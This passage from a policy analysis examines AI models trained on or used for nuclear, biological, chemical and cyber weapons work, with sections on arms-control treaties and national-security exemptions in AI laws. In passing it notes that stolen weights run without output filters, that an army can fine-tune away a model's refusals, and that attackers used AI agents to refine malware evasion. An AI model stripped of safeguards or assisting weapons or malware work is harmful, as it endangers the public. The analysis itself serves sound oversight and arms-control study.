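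Their main precedent is a 1979 case in which the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had used publicly available information. The government replied that the danger lay in bringing certain concepts together for the first time, and the judge granted a preliminary injunction.

This argument is shaky for public chatbots, since it extends one preliminary ruling, which binds no other court, to a very different technology. It is much stronger for a model that a weapons laboratory trains on its own archive, because the text was Restricted Data before training began and the argument doesn't depend on what a reader could piece together. The exception for models that can be prevented from revealing what they contain doesn't help much here, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without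 its output filters.

The amount of secret text in the weights depends partly on memorisation, a model's tendency to store passages from its training data closely enough to repeat them. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token. Storing a distinctive passage that appears many times is an effective way to predict it, while learning the pattern works better for common facts that appear in many different wordings. Sandia Lab News reports that research will continue into how a shared model can understand the laboratories' data without memorising or replicating them.

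Even complete success wouldn't obviously make the weights safe to release. Restricted Data is a category of information, however it is worded, so a model that had memorised no sentence from the archive but could explain a design principle in new words would still be communicating Restricted Data. If anything, a model that could explain the material would be more useful to a foreign weapons programme than one that could only recite fragments.

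Federated training creates another way for data to leak. Each laboratory sends the server a changed version of the weights it received, and the changes reflect its data. Researchers have shown that an attacker can sometimes use these changes to reconstruct training examples or tell whether a particular record was in the training set. Differential privacy, which adds carefully measured random noise, limits the leak but tends to make the model worse. Kotevska and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated a way to measure the remaining leakage in realistic deployments of this size.

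American constitutional law would probably allow weights to be kept secret. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The obstacle for an international inspector is that a government that handed over the weights of a model trained on warhead data might also be handing over the data. The nuclear-armed states that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty have promised not to use such data to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons.

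### Plans under the Genesis Mission

Much of the rest is still only planned. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, is meant to link the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data into one AI platform. The department usually presents it as a science programme, but in *Genesis is sold as AI for science*, Scoles (2026) found that seven of its 26 published challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security. Some are defensive, such as detecting smuggled material or tracing its origin. Others concern the arsenal, and in these AI is meant to search the results of classified experiments and weapons tests. Williams writes that the platform will be used to improve warhead designs, discover new materials and speed up production.

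A week after the order, NNSA (2025) asked companies and universities for ideas on developing AI on classified systems and preparing training data. It said it wanted "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering", and listed faster nuclear weapons development among its aims. The request is evidence only of ambition, because it doesn't commit anyone to anything.

CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes a self-improvement loop in which AI helps design a simulation, a supercomputer runs it, and the results become training data for the next model. Applied to weapons, the loop would produce design information that no human had written down. Under the born secret doctrine, that information would be Restricted Data from the start, and the weights of every model trained on it quite possibly would be too.

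On 30 June 2026, NNSA launched a cloud with Amazon Web Services that may process Restricted Data at the "secret" level, the first cloud with agency-wide approval to do so (NNSA 2026). It connects laboratories, plants and other sites, and will run the agency's first Genesis workloads. AI models could run on this cloud, but the announcement names none, so it is not evidence that one is running there. Two weeks later, NNSA presented plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision (NNSA 2026). Vox reports that both are designed for AI and that one is for weapons research.

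The cloud may matter more for verification than the supercomputers. An inspector can at least visit a supercomputer, but staff at many sites can use a model in a shared cloud, and administrators can copy it from one server to another in minutes.

### How much a model adds

The United States has been building nuclear weapons since 1945, and its laboratories employ the designers, hold the test records and own some of the fastest computers in the world. The uplift from a model could be small for people who already know how to design a warhead. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Scoles that AI is "just another way of doing computers", and the laboratories have used computers since the 1940s. Bob Webster, Los Alamos's deputy director of weapons, told Vox that outsiders imagine his staff are building Skynet, the malevolent AI of the *Terminator* films, but that they are doing nothing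 like that.

This argument is partly persuasive, since giving o3 to a warhead designer does not create a new nuclear power. But NNSA's own claims count against the view that the models add little. If AI helped to build a test vehicle seven times faster, and if Genesis will improve warhead designs, then the models make expert designers better able to build nuclear weapons, which is weapons assistance. The agency may be overselling its AI, but a treaty partner would be foolish to assume so. Williams wants the ability to field "bespoke nuclear weapons" quickly and argues that it would discourage rivals from introducing novel weapons of their own, but the rivals may see it differently.

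The other view is that a model would concentrate knowledge now scattered among documents, computer codes and people, who eventually retire. Jennifer Roos, Terrier's technical lead, told Bartman that most of the people who created the archive are no longer at Los Alamos. A thief who stole a box of reports would still need specialists to interpret them. A model trained on the whole archive would put some of that expertise into a file that answers questions.

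Such a file can fit on an ordinary portable drive. Carlson gives the size of a 70-billion-parameter model as about 130 gigabytes. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls copying even files many times larger trivial for anyone with unrestricted access. CSIS says that unreleased weights and training data are valuable targets, and that partnerships with companies give an attacker more places to attack. If a contractor or cloud provider held something useful, an intruder might never have to enter a weapons laboratory.

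Several things limit this danger. The laboratories keep their classified machines off the internet, and a stolen model can't supply plutonium or enriched uranium. It would also make mistakes that a country without weapons designers would struggle to catch. Theft of the weights matters far less where the laboratory only runs a commercial model. Someone who stole o3 from Venado in 2025 would have got a valuable OpenAI product but no warhead data. Stealing Terrier's language models without its documents would also yield no warhead data.

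The sceptics are mostly judging what a model adds for a state that already has nuclear weapons, while those who worry about theft are judging what it would add for a state that doesn't. Theft seems the more serious concern because a state without nuclear weapons has a much wider gap in knowledge to fill, and the concern grows sharply when a laboratory goes from running models on its secrets to training models on them. A ban that treated running and training as the same activity would miss the most important change. Government sharing deserves as much attention as theft, since a state could give an ally a trained model's file and leave far less trace than it would by shipping equipment.

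### One agency as examiner and operator

NNSA and its laboratories also test commercial AI models for nuclear risks. Company staff without clearances can't write or mark such a test, because judging whether an answer about warheads is dangerous requires knowing the right answer, which is often Restricted Data. Even a list of good test questions could reveal which problems are worth solving.

Los Alamos National Laboratory says it assessed the reasoning abilities of OpenAI's models before o3 was deployed on Venado, and Anthropic has worked with NNSA since 2024 to test its Claude models on nuclear topics. Zhang and Henderson note that the Secretary of Energy can subpoena a developer whose model may be disclosing nuclear secrets. They want the government to publish clear thresholds and a regular process for testing models, because informal conversations may work for a few large companies but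 not for the smaller ones that will follow.

NNSA has a conflict of interest because it is a customer of the companies whose AI models it examines. If it found that a new commercial model was unusually good at warhead engineering, it should ask the company to suppress that ability, but it would also have good reason to ask for a copy that still had it. It could do both without breaking any US law. The published test result would then describe only the public version, which refuses to help with warhead engineering, and not the laboratories' version, which does help.

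Nothing suggests that NNSA has rigged a test, and the arrangement is sensible enough within the United States. But a foreign government reading an American declaration would have to trust a test that it can't repeat, run by an agency that wants better warheads, on a version of the model that the agency's own designers don't use. Moving the tests to another US agency would reduce the conflict of interest but not the foreign government's distrust.

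An international examiner would struggle to find qualified staff, because most people who can recognise good advice on warhead design learned to do so in the weapons programme of a nuclear-armed state. A treaty body would have to borrow these experts or ask only questions whose answers it could check against public knowledge. Such questions would miss the help that only experts can recognise.

Britain, France, Russia and China also maintain warheads without test explosions, so their weapons scientists have similar reasons to want simulations and AI to use with them. The American record does not indicate how far these countries have got. NNSA and its laboratories chose to publish most of that record, in press releases, a staff newspaper and conference slides, but another government could run the same kinds of model without publishing anything.

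## What the weapons treaties let governments do for defence

Staff at Los Alamos break no treaty when they use an AI model to improve a warhead. The United States is one of five countries that may keep nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which doesn't restrict how they design them. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons ban these weapons for all members but let them keep small amounts of anthrax or nerve agent to test vaccines and gas masks. Governments would almost certainly ask for similar permissions in a ban on AI weapons assistance, and a ministry could then call its dangerous model defensive.

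### The treaty clauses

Each treaty has rules for a state's own activity and rules for the help it gives others.

| Treaty | What a state may not do itself | What it may not do for others | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Article I: develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins that have no peaceful justification, or equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes | Article III: transfer these to anyone, or help any state, group of states or international organisation to acquire them | Article I: hold germs and toxins for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", in suitable types and quantities |
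| Chemical Weapons Convention | Article I: develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or use chemical weapons, or make military preparations to use them | Article I: transfer chemical weapons to anyone, or help anyone do what the convention bans | Article II(9): use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, protection against chemical weapons, military purposes that don't rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, and law enforcement |
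| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Article II: if it is a non-nuclear-weapon state, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek or receive help in making them | Article I: if it is a nuclear-weapon state, transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire them | Use nuclear energy peacefully and, if it is one of the five nuclear-weapon states, keep its weapons |

The biological convention does not list the use of biological weapons among its bans. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), it supplements the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which already prohibited use. Members have since agreed that using such weapons would also violate the convention.

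The Chemical Weapons Convention has the broadest rule on assistance. Its members promise never to help "anyone" do what it bans, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the treaty. "Anyone" includes a company or a terrorist group.

Under the treaty text published by the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Because of the limit on quantity, a government cannot justify a stockpile just by claiming a permitted purpose. Testing gas masks takes very little nerve agent, so a government with 50 tonnes of it could not plausibly say the stock was for protection.

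An AI model has no quantity comparable to an amount of a chemical. One copy can answer one question or a million, and making another copy costs almost nothing. An inspector applying the chemical convention's test to a model would have to judge it by its type and its owner's stated purpose, perhaps using a log of users and their questions.

### A biodefence model

Suppose a defence ministry trains a model on data about dangerous pathogens to predict which mutations would let a strain evade a vaccine. Merely having the model would probably not breach the biological convention, because it is not a germ, a toxin or a delivery device, but using it could, depending on the purpose. Scientists may ask it the same question to improve the vaccine, which is a protective purpose, or to help develop a weapon. A harder case is a team that creates the dangerous strain to test whether the existing vaccine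 stops it.

Giving the model to another state would breach Article III if it helped that state acquire germs for weapons, but not if the same file went to a vaccine programme.

A ban on weapons assistance could go further and prohibit states from possessing any model capable of such assistance, on the grounds that anyone who can query it can get dangerous help. Breaches would be easier to judge, but governments would lose a useful tool against epidemics and attacks. It would probably be better to permit such models and require states to declare them.

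The chemical convention shows that a treaty can permit defensive work and still require states to declare it. A state may make small amounts of nerve agents and other chemicals on the convention's strictest list for protective research, but it must declare the facility and accept inspections. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) reports that the OPCW carried out every inspection of such facilities that it had planned for 2001, although a budget shortfall cut its overall programme from 293 inspections to 197.

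### A warhead model

The nuclear case differs because the treaty divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. These five do not breach the treaty by having a model trained on warhead data or by using it to design better warheads.

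Giving the model away could violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, depending on who receives it. If the United States gave it to a non-nuclear-weapon state that wanted a bomb, it would break its promise in Article I not to assist such states. That promise covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states, so it wouldn't apply if the United States gave the model to Britain. The treaty also bans transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", but that ban covers only nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosive devices and control over them, not model weights.

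A non-nuclear-weapon state would violate Article II if it received a foreign model to help it make a bomb. It is less clear whether the state would violate the article if its own scientists trained the model, because the article bans making and acquiring weapons but does not explicitly mention design studies. Such a model would be alarming evidence of the government's intentions, but perhaps not a breach in itself. International nuclear inspectors would have difficulty finding it, since the safeguards in Article III apply to nuclear material.

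A ban on weapons assistance without an exemption would take away a freedom that the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves to the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises, and they would probably refuse to sign it. With an exemption, their laboratories could keep their models, and the only breach would be transferring one to a country without nuclear weapons. An inspection at Los Alamos would then reveal little about compliance, because having the models there would be lawful. The other parties would need to know how many copies existed and where they went.

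### A model that finds software flaws

No comparable treaty bans offensive cyber tools, and several governments openly maintain forces that use them. Defenders also need much of the same technology. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes defenders who use generative AI to find vulnerabilities in source code. It also describes an attacker who used several AI agents to test malicious code against security products and refine ways of evading them.

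Three press reports from the summer of 2026 show how many purposes one model can serve. Anthropic's Mythos, which the NSA was reportedly using before its public release, appears in all of them:

- Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relays a report that the agency was using the model for attack, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency.
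- Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, cites a US official who said that the model had found these flaws in an authorised exercise and not in an outside breach.
- Stanciuc (2026), in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*, reports, also from unnamed sources, that the civilian agency CISA was scanning government software for bugs with it.

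The claim about attack operations is second-hand, and it isn't clear from the reports whether all three users had identical versions. Still, none of the uses is technically surprising. The Army has said more about defence. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reports that an Army Cyber Command task force has "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team of AI agents.

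A ban on possessing such models would also take them away from people who repair software, so a treaty would mainly have to restrict their use. Marova's military team may break into its own server to find a flaw and fix it. If it uses the same flaw to shut down another country's hospitals, it has carried out a severe cyberattack. Between these extremes, the team might find a flaw in widely used software and keep it secret for later use. What the team does with a flaw is probably better evidence of its purpose than anything in the model's weights, but military agencies closely guard their records of what they do with flaws.

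Transfer is a different problem, because allies share these tools openly. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in a November 2026 exercise. A treaty could permit such sharing for defence. It would have to cover access to models as well as copies of them, because a government can let an ally query a model without handing over the weights.

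### The undeclared germ projects of 2001

There has already been a dispute under the biological convention about defensive work that a government left out of its declarations. On 4 September 2001, the *New York Times* article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed three secret American projects.

In 1997 the CIA began a project called Clear Vision to learn how well a Soviet bomblet, a miniature bomb, would spread germs as a fine mist. Its spies failed to obtain one, so the agency built a replica and had a contractor test it. In a project called Bacchus, Pentagon experts assembled a germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment that anyone could buy. Both teams used harmless substitutes for the germs. In a third project, Jefferson, which was still at the planning stage, the Pentagon's intelligence agency intended to recreate a strain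 of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it.

Since the 1980s, members of the convention have exchanged annual declarations that cover their biodefence research. The United States usually gave more detail than most. Zanders and colleagues cite an analysis of 1998 data in which the United States listed 18 facilities and 1,063 staff. But it had never declared Clear Vision, Bacchus or the Nevada site. The anthrax work wasn't yet due for declaration, because the Pentagon approved it only in October 2001. The declarations are politically but not legally binding, so an omission does not in itself violate the convention.

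The Pentagon's spokesperson, Victoria Clarke, defended the work the same day in the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001). She said that the convention allows purely defensive research with small quantities of an agent, and that the anthrax plan was going through legal reviews and briefings to Congress. She also said the work had to be secret because information about it would help hostile countries. The CIA defended Clear Vision by saying that its device lacked a fuse and other parts and could not have worked as a weapon.

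Rosenberg (2003), in *Defending Against Biodefence*, replied that the convention's exception for protective purposes covers germs and toxins but not the devices that deliver them. The convention bans delivery devices "designed to use" germs for hostile purposes, and Rosenberg reads "designed" as describing the object, whatever its builder intends. On this reading, a working bomblet would be illegal even in a purely defensive project. Rosenberg also doubted that the missing fuse mattered, since the testers must have set off the device somehow to see how it spread its contents.

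Her argument is strong against Clear Vision but much weaker against the Nevada factory, which made no actual weapons agent. Experts disagreed even about Clear Vision. A State Department official thought the convention barred even a partial model of a germ bomb, while CIA lawyers thought the defensive intent made it legal. James Leonard, who had led the delegation that negotiated the convention, told the *Times* that the research as described to him was "foolish, but not illegal". The convention had no inspectorate to examine the projects, and no authoritative body ever found a breach.

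The secrecy did damage anyway. Some officials admitted to Miller and colleagues that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had run the same three projects. Zanders and colleagues warned that such countries could now plausibly deny that their own suspicious work was offensive. According to *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), an editorial in a Harvard and Sussex journal, routinely declaring biodefence work would generally reassure other states, but learning of it only through a leak could weaken their restraint.

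The omission could have happened without a central decision to deceive. Former officials told the *Times* that the Pentagon had not reported the germ factory to the White House, and that nobody had briefed President Clinton on the projects. An official who compiled a national declaration in good faith could easily have missed them. A declaration could also miss an AI model that one intelligence agency had fine-tuned on a few servers, so a treaty would need to require each government to search its own agencies before filing its declaration.

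In July 2001, weeks before the revelations, the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have added mandatory declarations and site visits to the convention. One of its objections applies equally to AI. Full declarations of biodefence work would expose national-security secrets, but if states could leave facilities out, a violator could hide a weapons programme in those it had lawfully not declared. Clarke denied that keeping these projects secret had influenced the rejection, although she listed the exposure of biodefence capabilities among the protocol's faults. But administration officials told the *Times* that secrecy had been a significant reason. *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2001) argued that the American worry supported the protocol, because if even its mild checks might expose secret biodefence work, they would also make a real violator less confident of staying hidden.

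To resolve the dilemma, Rosenberg proposed declaring the projects and opening them to inspection while keeping sensitive results secret. Clarke gave this some support by saying that the details published so far had not harmed the program. For AI, states could have a binding duty to declare that a defensive model exists, who runs it and what it is for, without revealing its training data or the flaws it has found. Failing to declare a model would then be a breach in itself, with no need to prove what the model was for. Governments would still object that the declarations would show adversaries which buildings to watch.

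## National-security exemptions in AI laws

Concerns about secrecy have already largely prevailed in domestic AI laws. Many of these laws contain a national-security exemption, a clause that excludes military, defence or intelligence activity. If a treaty copied such a clause, Marova could lawfully leave its fourth model out of its declaration. A treaty without one could still be hard to implement, because officials who have never regulated the defence ministry's models may be unable to find out which models it has.

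### The wording of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out its national-security exemption in Article 2(3). Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, gives guidance on how to read it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces both.

The article excludes AI systems "where and in so far" someone sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The words "in so far" limit the exemption to those uses, so the same system can be exempt on an air base but regulated in a hospital.

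The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption for sellers, because a company that offers one system for both defence and civilian purposes must comply with the Act. It restricts military buyers much less. Under Recital 24, armed forces may use that same system for defence without their use falling under the Act. They may also use a purely civilian product "with or without modification", so an army can retrain a commercial system and remain exempt.

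The EU AI Act's exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". A contractor that fine-tunes a model for an intelligence service is therefore as exempt as the service itself, and so is a cloud company that hosts the model. The exemption also covers systems outside the EU whose output is used in the EU only for defence, which would include a model on American servers queried by a French officer.

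Recital 24 also covers military systems that are later used for civilian purposes. If the police borrow an army's system, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use and the police have to make the system comply. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, expect that such a system would usually count as high-risk and have to meet all the requirements for that class. They doubt that anyone can guarantee this will happen. Their doubt is fair, since the regulator would never have seen the system before and would have to learn of the transfer from an insider.

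All of this concerns AI systems, meaning a model together with the software through which people use it. But the duties most relevant to weapons assistance apply to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations carries systemic risk, and its provider must then evaluate it and reduce the risk. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found no jurisdiction in its sample outside the EU with a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

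The defence exemption in Article 2 mentions only AI systems, whereas the article's research exemptions cover "AI systems or AI models". Read literally, the defence exemption would not cover a company that sold a general-purpose model only to an army, and the company would have to meet all the duties for such models. A court might well reject this reading, because Article 2(3) also protects the member states' powers over national security, whoever carries out the work for them. The drafters may not have considered the issue.

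### Three cases under the Act

Suppose Marova is an EU member and its defence ministry trains a model from scratch for its own engineers. The model duties would not apply, because they cover only models that a provider places on the market. The rules for systems do cover those an organisation builds for its own use, but Article 2(3) would exempt the ministry's system. Deleting that exemption would change little, because the strictest of those rules apply to listed high-risk uses, such as policing, hiring and border control, and weapons research is not listed. The ministry would still have no duty under the Act to test whether its model can help design a weapon.

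Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model to the public and to Marova's army. The public sale triggers the model duties, so the company must evaluate the model and keep documents on it. The army then fine-tunes its copy, removing the refusals, but the company's evaluation does not cover the altered copy.

The company could also make the military version itself and sell it separately. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), expects developers with both civilian and national-security customers to need at least two versions, but doubts that a version built only for national security would be profitable. OpenAI and xAI already offer government versions in the United States, which suggests that such versions can be profitable there. Vogiatzoglou's doubt may be more justified in a small European state.

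The third case is a police cybercrime unit whose system writes code for breaking into suspects' phones. The Act's definition of law enforcement, given in *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), includes preventing threats to public security, so the system is within the Act's scope. Marova's interior minister then moves the unit into a new national security centre and renames the system. The new label has no legal effect by itself. The exemption applies if officers now work only on foreign spies, but not if they still use the system in fraud cases, because its purpose is then not exclusively national security.

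Terrorism is harder to classify, because the EU's Court of Justice includes it in its definition of national security, yet EU law also regulates it as a matter of public security. The Court separates the two by how serious and specific the threat is. Vogiatzoglou points out that a developer can hardly apply this test in advance, when deciding which rules to build for. The best evidence of how the unit uses the system would be its case log, which the centre holds. National authorities share responsibility for enforcing the boundary, and some may be reluctant to enforce it. Vogiatzoglou cites the scandal over Pegasus, a phone-hacking tool, as a bad precedent for how broadly governments invoke national security to avoid EU oversight.

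### The dispute over EU case law

The words "regardless of the type of entity" may conflict with an earlier ruling. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice considered national laws that made telecommunications companies keep data about their customers. Governments argued that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Court held that EU law still applied because the laws imposed duties on private companies, and that only what a state does without involving a private party falls outside EU law.

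A Verfassungsblog post presents Article 2(3) as an attempt to avoid this ruling. Member states first tried to put almost the same wording into a draft privacy regulation in 2021, a year after the judgment. Vogiatzoglou argues that the Court's case law is part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above the Act, so the Court could narrow the exemption if someone brought a case.

Member states can reply that the Court was interpreting a different text. The privacy directive in that case regulates telecommunications companies throughout, and the Court read its security exemption as covering only the state's own activities. The Court contrasted this with a 1995 data-protection directive, whose exemption for state security applied regardless of who handled the data. Member states can argue that EU lawmakers may therefore choose a broader exemption if they write it clearly, and that they did so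 in the AI Act.

Constantino and van der Linden conclude, more modestly, that the treaties did not require the EU to exempt national security from the Act. That seems the safer reading. On this reading, the EU could have regulated the companies that supply its members' armies but chose not to. This is a good political criticism, but it does not make the exemption unlawful.

Even if the critics got every change they want, it would do little for a ban on weapons assistance, because the Act would again cover private suppliers but not a ministry's own engineers. Verfassungsblog mentions data-protection law as a further safeguard, since it still applies when an agency uses personal data that a private company collected. This could restrain a surveillance model, but a model trained on pathogen genomes or software flaws may contain no personal data.

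### Exemptions outside the EU

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national-security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. The December 2023 draft that Constantino and van der Linden discuss would have exempted only "essential" security interests, but the final text drops that word.

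Vogiatzoglou finds the exemption hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, also a Council of Europe treaty, has no such general exclusion. That convention still binds states when they use AI for national security, but it has no rule on whether a model may explain how to make a nerve agent.

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the presidential decree that fills in its details took effect on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The Act exempts AI that the decree designates as developed and used exclusively for defence or national security (Chambers' *A New Era for AI*). The South Korean government therefore has a large part in deciding which systems are exempt, whereas the EU exemption depends on a general definition that a court can interpret.

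Kim Yong-min, an opposition member of parliament, objected to the exemption when a committee debated South Korea's AI Basic Act in December 2024, two weeks after the president's failed attempt to impose martial law. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, Kim said that a decree could exclude practically everything, and asked whether the exemption might cover AI that tracked the location of lawmakers, as had happened during the martial-law crisis. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that this was only a basic law and that defence should get its own legislation if necessary.

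That legislation still did not exist almost two years later. On 27 January 2026, days after the Act took effect, 33 lawmakers from the two largest parties submitted a defence AI bill. They noted that no separate law regulated how the military develops, operates and safeguards AI, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). On 6 November the president's AI strategy committee adopted a rule that ministries should amend existing laws before proposing new ones. The committee made an exception for defence and national security, where it will consider a separate law first, according to 김's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (2026).

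In July, 강 (2026) reported in *군사비밀 데이터도 AI 학습에 활용…국방 AI 플랫폼 고도화 착수* that the defence ministry was preparing to buy a platform for training and running AI on data up to the level of military secrets. The budget is about 21.4 billion won, and the work should take about 15 months. Models trained on the platform would probably fall under the exemption, and the ministry may have them before parliament has decided what rules they should follow. Nothing suggests that the platform is for weapons of mass destruction.

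California took another approach in SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers that train general-purpose models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The largest of these developers must publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". Legislators added this exclusion by amendment, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

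The exclusion removes a kind of risk from the definition, but the developer and its model are still subject to the law. A company that supplies a model to Los Alamos does not have to assess the risk that the laboratory's designers will use it to improve a warhead, because their work is lawful federal activity. The company must still assess the risk that a criminal will use the same model for help with a nerve agent.

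SB 53 might require a company to reveal that a military version of its model exists. A developer must publish a report whenever it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, but lending it to an agency mainly for evaluation does not count. Supplying the Pentagon with a retrained version therefore appears to require a report. The company could redact the report to protect national security, but it would have to describe what it redacted and why, as far as secrecy allowed. This reading is untested, and federal secrecy law would probably prevail in a direct conflict.

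The definition covers cyberattacks more narrowly than weapons assistance. It includes only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so a military hacker who uses the model as an assistant is outside it even without the federal exclusion. The US Constitution bars states from controlling federal operations, so California also could not regulate what the weapons designers at Lawrence Livermore do with their own models, even though the laboratory is in the state.

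New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, likewise places its duties on large developers of frontier models. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services that providers offer to the public in mainland China, so a model that a ministry uses only internally falls outside their scope without a defence exemption.

### Missing rules and unpublished ones

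A government that exempts its military from an AI law may still have strict internal rules for military AI. Outsiders usually can't tell. Schwab and colleagues ran into this problem when they mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, among them the EU, Britain, India, Israel and South Korea. (They chose jurisdictions without a frontier developer, so the United States and China are not in the sample.)

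The survey recorded a "confirmed absence" of civilian rules only after a researcher had searched a jurisdiction's official sources and an outside expert had identified no further instrument. It did not attempt this for defence and national security, where any count would have been incomplete. Exemptions like the EU's recur across the sample, and the rules that apply instead are often unpublished, so a rule missing from the public record may not exist or may be secret.

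This was a decision about method, so it is not evidence of how many secret rules there are. A foreign government would face the same difficulty with Marova. If Marova declared that its defence ministry forbids its models to help with chemical weapons, the foreign government could not confirm or refute this from the public record. Nor could it conclude that the ministry had no such rule if Marova published nothing.

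Only 22% of the civilian provisions that Schwab and colleagues found were in binding law. Prohibitions covered uses of an AI system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. A ban on weapons assistance would restrict what a model is able or willing to provide, so most of these governments would need new law for their companies as well as their ministries.

### Why governments want exemptions

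The EU exempts national security from its AI law mainly because the EU has only the powers its member states have given it, and its founding treaty makes national security their sole responsibility. If the European Commission tried to inspect a French intelligence service's models, it would face a serious legal challenge from France, even if the inspection were justified.

Secrecy is another good reason for the exemptions. AI laws require operators to document their systems, register some of them and report incidents. If an intelligence service did this through a civilian regulator, it would reveal its abilities and limits to many people. Deadlines designed for commercial products also make little sense for a unit that has to respond to an attack on the same day.

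Other laws may already regulate some of the AI use that the EU's AI Act exempts on national-security grounds. Constantino and van der Linden describe a 2017 Dutch law that requires the country's intelligence service to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms. These duties resemble some of those in the AI Act, so applying the Act to the service as well might add little. They are more concerned about states whose intelligence services have a questionable record, and they would have preferred common European rules.

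South Korea's exemption was similarly based on the assumption that other agencies dealt with defence and security separately and that civilian rules would fit these fields badly, according to CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*. But CSIS found no clear legal basis for military AI outside the Act either. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, and several digital-rights organisations object to the exemptions more broadly and want the AI Act's minimum safeguards to cover systems with potential military and national-security uses.

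The governments have strong reasons not to publish information about their models or admit civilian inspectors, but much weaker reasons to tell no one. Under SB 53, large developers send California's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The office must limit who sees these reports, and the public has no right to obtain them. A defence ministry could report in the same way to a small office whose staff have security clearances, and that office could later prepare the national declaration.

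### From exemption to omission

A domestic exemption does not entitle a state to leave a model out of an international declaration. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. For example, a domestic exemption for military chemicals would not release a government from its duty under the Chemical Weapons Convention to declare protective work.

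European governments would find it particularly awkward to argue that the AI Act's exemption should carry over into a treaty. Recital 24 justifies excluding military AI partly on the ground that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for it, and a treaty banning AI weapons assistance would be part of that law. A government that relied on this reasoning for the Act could hardly argue in treaty talks that international law is also the wrong place to regulate military AI.

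A legal duty to declare models is of little use, however, if the people filling in the form can't get the information. Suppose that Marova has ratified a ban with no exemption, and an official in its foreign ministry has to list every model. The civilian models are fairly easy to list, because companies already keep documents on them for a regulator. The prime minister can order the defence ministry to provide a full list of its own, in most systems of government without a new statute. But the order has to reach every unit with a model and override rules that keep secret projects from officials in other ministries. This kind of reporting failed in the United States in the 1990s, when the Pentagon did not tell the White House about its germ factory in Nevada.

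An order to the ministry does not bind its contractors, such as the software firm that altered the model or the company that hosts it, and their contracts may forbid them to discuss the work. The official needs a statute that compels contractors to answer and protects them when they do. Even a statute might not be enough if the host is a foreign company with servers abroad.

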